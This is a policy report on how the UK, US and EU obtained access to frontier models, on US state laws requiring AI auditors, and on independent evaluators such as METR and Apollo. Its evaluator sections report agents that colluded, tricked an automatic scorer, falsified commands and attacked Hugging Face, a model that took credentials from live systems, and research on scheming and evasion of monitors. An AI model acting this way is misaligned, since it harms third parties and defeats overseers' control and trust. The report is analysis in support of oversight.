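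The legal tool also suited the problem poorly. Officials were worried about a flaw in a product's safeguards, but they used a rule about who may receive technology. In practice, American users lost access too. Someone who knew both export law and how Anthropic ran its service could have predicted that. Officials may also have predicted it and welcomed it, since they had been asking the company to take the models down.

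The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, attribute this decision to talks between Lutnick and senior Anthropic executives. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The bureau is the Commerce office that runs export controls.

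Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The tests probably made it easier to lift the controls, but they are unlikely to have decided the matter.

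Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues that they should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The episode shows that the US government can stop a frontier model within a day. Ten days earlier, the president's executive order on AI testing had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

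### The EU: five months without the model

By May the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, but it is unclear whether they had formally asked. When a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether they had, he avoided the question.

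Pressure on Anthropic grew that month. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to request access in person, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that after a meeting there on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA.

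Anthropic and the EU still had to agree on terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times, the EU needed a secure way to use the model, and the two sides also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. The American export controls then interrupted the talks. Even after Lutnick lifted the controls, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, Techzine reports.

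On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA and UK AISI did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards would affect the results.

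It is unclear whether the AI Office's new powers, which took effect on 2 August, made a difference, but the prospect of a legal demand could have given Anthropic a reason to grant access first. In May, Regnier promised that the Commission would use the powers to get Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Office sent its first formal questions about model security to leading developers in late August, about two weeks before ENISA's access became public.

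However, Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the result. Access also went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, and there is no public sign that the Commission ordered an evaluation. The power to test a model comes from Article 92 of the Act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* treats the case as an early example of the Act at work but cites Article 55, which sets out companies' duties. The new powers probably did little more than strengthen the Commission's position in a voluntary negotiation.

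ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September and had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). With much the same staff, it waited five months for Anthropic's model, so the companies' choices and the American restrictions explain the delay better than a lack of experts does. The EU's lack of a secure testing platform, which is not due until the end of 2026, may have contributed, but ENISA received OpenAI's models without one.

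### Comparing the three

| Government | Experts | Access | Legal power | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Large technical team with tests ready | Mythos Preview by April; no Mythos 5.1 in September | None over the model's release | Quick warnings to businesses |
| US | Small, skilled team at CAISI | CAISI tested the models; CISA waited two months for Mythos Preview | Export controls, in the hands of political officials | Both June models offline for about two weeks or more |
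| EU | Small teams at the AI Office and ENISA | None until ENISA received Mythos 5, announced in September | Strong from 2 August, with no sign that the Commission used it to get access | No visible effect by mid-September |

More experts would probably have changed little in any of the three places. Britain already had enough to test the model well. The United States had some, but the people making the decision mostly acted without them. In the EU, 50 more testers could not have tested a Mythos model until September. The American case also shows that a government with legal power but little expert input can make a drastic decision whose basis nobody outside government can check.

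These conclusions rest on one company's dealings with three governments, and its relationship with each was different. Wingrove and Metz reported that Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon had broken down by March, while Britain had an agreement to test the company's models. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, so diplomacy may have influenced who got access. Expertise may also have helped Britain get the model, because a company gains more from a skilled tester than from a weak one. Three cases are too few to separate that effect from the effect of Britain's close ties with the United States.

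The case also concerns only cyberattacks, where companies and governments both want early access to repair their own systems. Governments might find it harder to get a model to test whether it deceives its users, since the developer would gain less from sharing it. Anthropic had also chosen to limit the release of Mythos before any government intervened. A developer that put an equally capable model on general sale would have given all three governments much less time.

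A shortage of experts could matter more in the EU now that ENISA has two frontier models to test. The Next Web notes that ENISA is not large and that it is unclear what would happen if it found a serious problem. The AI Office would have to decide whether ENISA's results met the legal standard for action or whether it needed to retest the model itself. Farrell notes that the EU also has a €9 million tender for evaluations by outside organisations, which could add testers faster than the Commission can hire them.

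## Laws that require outside auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers can make AI companies pay for them instead. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California passed two laws on AI auditors that September but does not require any developer to use an auditor. New York dropped its audit requirement before its law took effect. Auditors under these laws have to decide whether a company's technical work satisfies a legal duty, so they need both technical and legal expertise.

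### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it does about them. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

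The audits start on the same day or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the Act. Besides the framework, that section requires developers to publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

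The ban on false statements could make the audit much harder. In the hacking case at the start of this report, a company stated that its model could not break into a defended network. In Illinois, that statement would violate the law if it were materially false, unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could read the company's test records and accept them, but checking whether the statement was true would probably require testing the model.

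It is unclear whether auditors can insist on using the model. The Act gives them "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not mention models. Developers may impose security rules, such as a ban on taking notes or removing materials, which suggests that the drafters mainly had documents in mind. A developer could refuse access to the model on that basis, and the auditor could reply that nobody can check a claim about a model without using it.

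### Who may audit, and who sees the report

The Illinois Act's requirements for auditor competence are quite short, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as detailed. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, this wording could allow a firm that once hired such people to qualify even if none of them worked on the audit. The Act does not require regulatory expertise. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but that phrase comes from financial audit, and frontier AI safety has no equivalent standards yet.

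Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team but does not explicitly forbid such conflicts. A former engineer who still owned shares in the developer could apparently take part. This is lenient, but a stricter rule would shrink the pool of auditors, as the EU's rule shrinks the pool of candidates for its scientific panel.

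The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the work and describe their methods. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact but must describe and justify each redaction. State officials can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

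The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can incur these penalties by failing to have an audit or by breaking their own framework. The Act does not penalize auditors for poor work.

### How many auditors Illinois might need

Nobody knows yet how many companies the Act covers. Covered companies must register with the state from January 2027, and the emergency management agency will then publish a list. The following calculation assumes eight developers, and its team sizes and durations are also assumptions.

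Suppose an audit takes six people four months. The team might have two model testers, a security specialist, an expert in internal controls, a lawyer, and a leader who can follow both the technical and the legal work. The yearly total is

8 developers × 6 people × 4/12 of a year = 16 staff-years

The answer depends heavily on what the auditors actually do.

| Assumed type of audit | Team | Months | Staff-years, 8 developers | Staff-years, 15 developers |
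|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and internal records | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Records, interviews and close reading of test logs | 6 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| All of this, plus new tests of the models | 12 | 6 | 48 | 90 |

Many of the 600 or so people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025 work for the developers and could not audit their own employers, so finding sixteen staff-years for audits would be harder than it looks from that total. The most thorough type of audit would take 48 staff-years, about as many as METR and Apollo Research had combined that year.

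The number of auditors needed at one time could also exceed the yearly average. If all eight developers wanted the six-person audit in the same four months, they would need 48 people at once, including eight leaders, who would be the hardest to find.

An audit could also cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, which is $1 million. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $454,000 a year for each employee of the US testing centre, the six-person audit would cost each developer about $908,000, and a private auditor would probably charge more. Bad publicity and the higher fines for repeat violations therefore give developers stronger reasons to comply than the first fine does.

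### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, and must develop procedures for suspending them.

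Designation could therefore be good evidence of competence if the agency sets demanding criteria, but the law expressly does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission, including an academic expert in AI safety, to write standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission and leaves the criteria to the existing agency.

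SB 813 gives companies one reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, a court can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that wants an audit for this purpose will prefer an auditor who seems likely to give a favourable report.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the AI controls that companies need for compliance with state law. As the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows, an applicant must supply:

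- its name and contact details
- the laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate

The law sets no examination or minimum experience for registration, and the agency does not have to verify a firm's claims before registering it as an auditor. Registration therefore shows that a firm has identified itself and described its methods, but not that the methods work.

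Registered auditors do have useful duties. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, so a firm can combine technical and legal specialists. The team's report must disclose any material gaps in access, such as not being able to see a model it needed to examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. But someone has to notice a bad audit first, and few readers could tell from a report that the testing was weak.

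Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on reports, independence and team skills. This brings in a large profession whose members already know how to gather evidence and sign opinions they may have to defend in court. Their standards require professional competence, but the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates complaints against them, has no obvious way to judge whether an accountant's team tested a frontier model properly.

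Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and start discussing a job with the company days later. A longer ban would make the report more credible, but it might also deter good testers, because a job at an AI company could pay far more than auditing.

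Registration could also become expensive. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If the final version cost $5 million a year and 50 registered auditors covered it through equal fees, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit that specialises in testing models might not be able to.

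### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Capitol News Illinois reported in July 2026 that New York still required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. That is probably wrong, because Davis Wright Tremaine wrote the same month that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also notes that both states only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

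Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules under it. The office must also set up channels for reporting safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When Davis Polk wrote about the final law, the office did not yet have a name. Its staff size and budget are unclear.

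The department supervises banks and insurers, so it already has people who know how to examine a company and defend a decision, but it will probably have to hire technical safety experts. Without audits to rely on, the office will also have to read the developers' reports itself and notice when they have left out an important test.

### Judging auditors without experts

A state turns to outside auditors partly because it lacks experts of its own, but it then needs experts to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Illinois largely avoids having to judge auditors by letting each developer choose its own without state approval. If a developer hired an incompetent firm, the attorney general could perhaps sue the developer for failing to get the audit the Act requires. The state would then have to prove in court that the firm was incompetent, and the developer would have plenty of experts to defend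 its choice.

Officials without technical knowledge will probably judge auditors by their credentials. They can easily check a firm's certificates and past clients, but neither shows that the firm can uncover what a model is able to do. California's agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the subject, and rivals may point out flaws in each other's suggestions. But all the companies would benefit from criteria that approve cheap and undemanding auditors.

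Illinois can pay for staff by charging developers the full cost of administering the Act. Five specialists at $454,000 each would cost about $2.3 million a year, or $284,000 per developer if there were eight. However, the Act does not exempt the emergency management agency from normal state pay rules, so the agency may have the money for good specialists but not be allowed to pay them enough.

States could also test auditors directly by giving each applicant a model with planted flaws and counting how many the applicant found. A few experts would have to design the test, but other officials could mark it because they would have the answers. Several states could share one test, perhaps with help from the federal testing centre. The test would measure only technical skill, not whether an auditor would report a serious flaw in a paying client's model.

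### Federal proposals

The draft Great American AI Act, Representative Jay Obernolte's wider package, would create verification organisations licensed by the federal testing centre. The centre is much better placed than a state emergency agency to judge technical skill. But its team is small, and licensing would take time away from testing models. It would also need more lawyers, since a firm that lost its licence would probably challenge the decision.

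Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its own if they were at least substantially equivalent and included independent audits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, probably wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. It may create some demand for auditors before the Illinois rules begin. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could look for another auditor or stop taking part.

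Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay market salaries because federal pay scales would not apply. Employing 100 people on packages of $1 million a year would cost $100 million annually, or about $17 million for each of the six companies that signed the accord. The companies could afford that, although the total is ten times the federal centre's appropriation.

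This proposal deals most directly with the pay gap, but its weakness is independence. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body with six members paying equal shares would get about a sixth of its income from each, and the companies would have a strong incentive to influence its rules. A government agency could supervise the body, as one does with FINRA, but that agency would also need people who understood the work.

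### Will demand create the supply?

Supporters of audit laws can argue that the laws will themselves end the shortage, because firms will train auditors once developers have to buy audits. US securities laws of the 1930s similarly created steady work for financial auditors by requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have independent audits. But the United States already had licensed accountants and established bookkeeping methods by then, and AI auditors have much less to build on. Even AB 1405 requires them to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

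Financial auditing also shows that a profession can grow while lacking basic safeguards. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but had not inspected the goods. The profession made physical inventory checks a standard part of audits only after the scandal. Congress did not create a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies until 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

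An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a developer's test records without examining the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises a cyber test before every release, and the developer runs one that gives the model ten minutes per task. The auditor could truthfully report that the developer had kept its promise, even if the model could break into a network in an hour. The Illinois Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether the developer's tests and risk thresholds are any good. It may even encourage vague frameworks, because they are easier to comply with.

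Checking documents still has some value. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from asking companies to describe their safety processes to making them show that those processes work. A competent accountant or lawyer could find that a company had skipped a test it promised, or that nobody senior had read the results. Firms could probably train enough people to do this in the 18 months between the Act's signing and the first audits.

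The supply of people who can test models will probably grow more slowly, and the Act gives developers little reason to pay for testing. If a document check satisfies the law, an audit firm that also employs model testers will have to charge more than its competitors for work its clients don't need. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stricter federal rule, which the California Assembly committee quotes at length. The rule would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and have them publish any disagreement with the developer's main claims about risk. Anthropic also wanted the government to help the field of evaluators grow, so it evidently did not expect demand alone to be enough.

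In the short term, audit laws could worsen the shortage in government. Audit firms can pass salary costs on to developers, so they can outbid the AI Office or the US testing centre for testers. After a few years, some of those testers might move into government, where their experience of judging evidence against a legal standard would be especially useful. A regulator could probably recruit them more easily than staff from a frontier company, because the testers would be giving up less pay.

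## Independent evaluators: the few organisations that can do the work

A handful of small organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models, and audit firms that want to test models properly will probably try to recruit from them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says these evaluators occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until the summer of 2026. Then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators have plenty of technical skill, but the developers largely decide what they may examine.

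### Who they are and who pays them

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their employees. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is seven times the annual appropriation of the US government's testing centre, although the donors may pay it over several years. METR also earns a little from advising the AI Office, and UK AISI is one of its funders. But it accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, and a company that fell out with METR could make METR's research much more expensive by withdrawing that support.

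In spring 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. Some of METR's other projects are very small. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had successfully done the same at OpenAI. Evidently, one or two good testers can find important flaws in a few weeks if a company gives them access.

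Redwood, another non-profit, also works on the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also assess frontier models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop methods and standards for audits. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which runs hacking tests, and Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

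It is unclear how many people at these organisations have worked as regulators or auditors. METR has a policy team, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. But its website lists no legal or audit team. Faculty can probably draw on more compliance experience through Accenture.

Donors also pay for some of the work that governments need. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money, gave $500,000 to the non-profit FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for an AI Office consortium. It justified the grant by saying the Office lacked the capacity to enforce the EU's safety standards. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then cut the model's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

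### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood were assessing the agents' behaviour and that their work would inform OpenAI's report. The security firm CrowdStrike was separately checking OpenAI's account of what the agents had done on the OpenAI and Hugging Face networks.

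*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified commands, although only in small experiments.

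The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, which made their report much stronger. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, which OpenAI had found through a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check that this set was reasonably complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for each one's author. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

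The evaluators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's infrastructure themselves.

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 72 working years for all of them.

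The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. That is about 11 times the cost of six days' work by three people, which would be about $36,000 at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $454,000 a year per employee. A government team with the same skills could not have worked this quickly on an ordinary budget.

The agents that did the reading missed data, invented differences between datasets and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators often found hard to understand. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. More experts could have checked more of the agents' work but would still have had to rely on the agents for most of the reading.

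OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message records but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

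### How an air crash investigation differs

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates airliner crashes in the United States with or without the consent of the airline and the manufacturer. It chooses its own questions, can subpoena records and witnesses, and often takes a year or more to publish its findings on the probable cause.

The most important difference from the OpenAI inquiry is probably who chooses the questions. The main purpose of a crash investigation is to explain how the failure happened. The closest equivalent in the Hugging Face case is explaining how the agents learned to behave as they did, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI studied this internally and, according to MINT Research, found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and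 that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The METR and Redwood team had no opportunity to check these findings.

The NTSB resembles independent AI evaluators in other ways. It also relies on the manufacturer's engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but it decides which companies take part and can exclude them. Like the evaluators, it can recommend changes but cannot order them.

The law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. OpenAI has no similar protection when it invites investigators in. In November 2026 California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A cautious company lawyer would see the lawsuit as a reason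 to share less with investigators.

The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to systematically record such incidents and submit the most serious for deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. The Hugging Face inquiry took only three people, so existing organisations could probably manage several such inquiries a year. A permanent body would still need people with regulatory expertise to obtain evidence from companies that refused to cooperate.

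### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the live systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Irregular ran the test environment, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. In some of those runs Claude Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that it was probably in a real system, and it took login credentials and reached a database of live records. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

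Checking whether a test network has a route to the internet is ordinary security work, so a shortage of frontier safety experts does not explain the error very well. Anthropic discovered the error only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own past tests. UK AISI, which has a much larger technical staff, also disclosed an incident that summer.

Meta and Google reportedly named Irregular in their own cases. If several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake can affect them all. Suppose each contractor has a 10% chance of making a serious configuration error. Two developers with separate contractors have a 1% chance of both being affected, while two that share a contractor and its setup have a 10% chance. The expected number of affected developers is the same in both cases, but a shared fault is harder to spot because neither developer's results look odd next to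 the other's.

A specialist contractor that works for several developers learns faster and can correct a fault for all of them. There may also be few good alternatives. The simplest precaution is for each developer to have another party check the contractor's environment before a test begins. Evaluators can also search their old results. By the end of August, METR (2026) had completed a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

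### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's staff and systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators employee-level access.

Apollo has a good technical reason for wanting outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. A model might begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so a test of the finished model would find nothing. Apollo has tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario, a late version sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one, as MINT Research notes. This shows that such behaviour can change a great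 deal during training, but not that it disappears before release.

Evaluators inside a company can also talk to the engineers and find out what happened after someone raised a warning. They can work during training, so they need not delay a launch the way a test just before release can.

By mid-October, METR had six people at Anthropic with employee-level access. One security professional quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because just keeping up with the documents would take most of their time. Anthropic had also chosen Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

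On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics soon pointed out how limited the agreements were, including Mother Jones in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limits | Source |
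|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Safety practices and risks | Six people | Global Security Mag |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Safety practices; details unsettled in October | Anthropic pays, and the parent company is a business partner | Tom's Guide |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
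| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring of training runs and models' inner workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers | ITPro |

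These projects could still produce important findings. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and welcomes the projects as a first step. But he argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because they are brief, give evaluators no access to the company's internal chat system and don't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI linked the projects to the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding than Altman's promise.

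### Who controls the evaluators

The main objection to embedded evaluators is that the developer chooses them, limits what they see and can end the arrangement. An evaluator with no legal right to be there has to stay on good terms with the developer. METR acknowledges this about its own work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where it explains that it tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies, although a regulator or customer would want them. It also asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

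On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Under the November terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

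That rule matters more because OpenAI fired three of the employees in early October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about the dismissals may well say less to an evaluator, even if the evaluator has excellent access to documents.

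The companies have legitimate secrets to protect. Evaluators can carry ideas to a rival without meaning to, and small organisations are attractive targets for thieves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

One precaution under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make the shortage of evaluators much worse. Placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, nearly three-quarters of the staff that METR and Apollo had between them in 2025. The restriction would also remove one of the main benefits of outside evaluators, their ability to compare companies.

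More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a condition that would seem to rule out Faculty.

### What a credible audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and 47 co-authors, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims. Auditors must also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up against attempts to deceive the auditor. It argues that even the best current assessments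 lack features normal in older industries.

By this definition, the Hugging Face inquiry was not an audit. The investigators had excellent access to some records, but they had no standard to judge OpenAI against and no permission to examine its safeguards. METR's work on a single training run at OpenAI probably won't count as an audit either, for similar reasons. A report that a developer has passed an audit would mean little unless it included the level of assurance and a list of what the auditor could not see.

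Even with better access and independence, evaluators would still have weak tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood, who said it was very difficult to learn much from results about a model outside the settings in which researchers had tested it.

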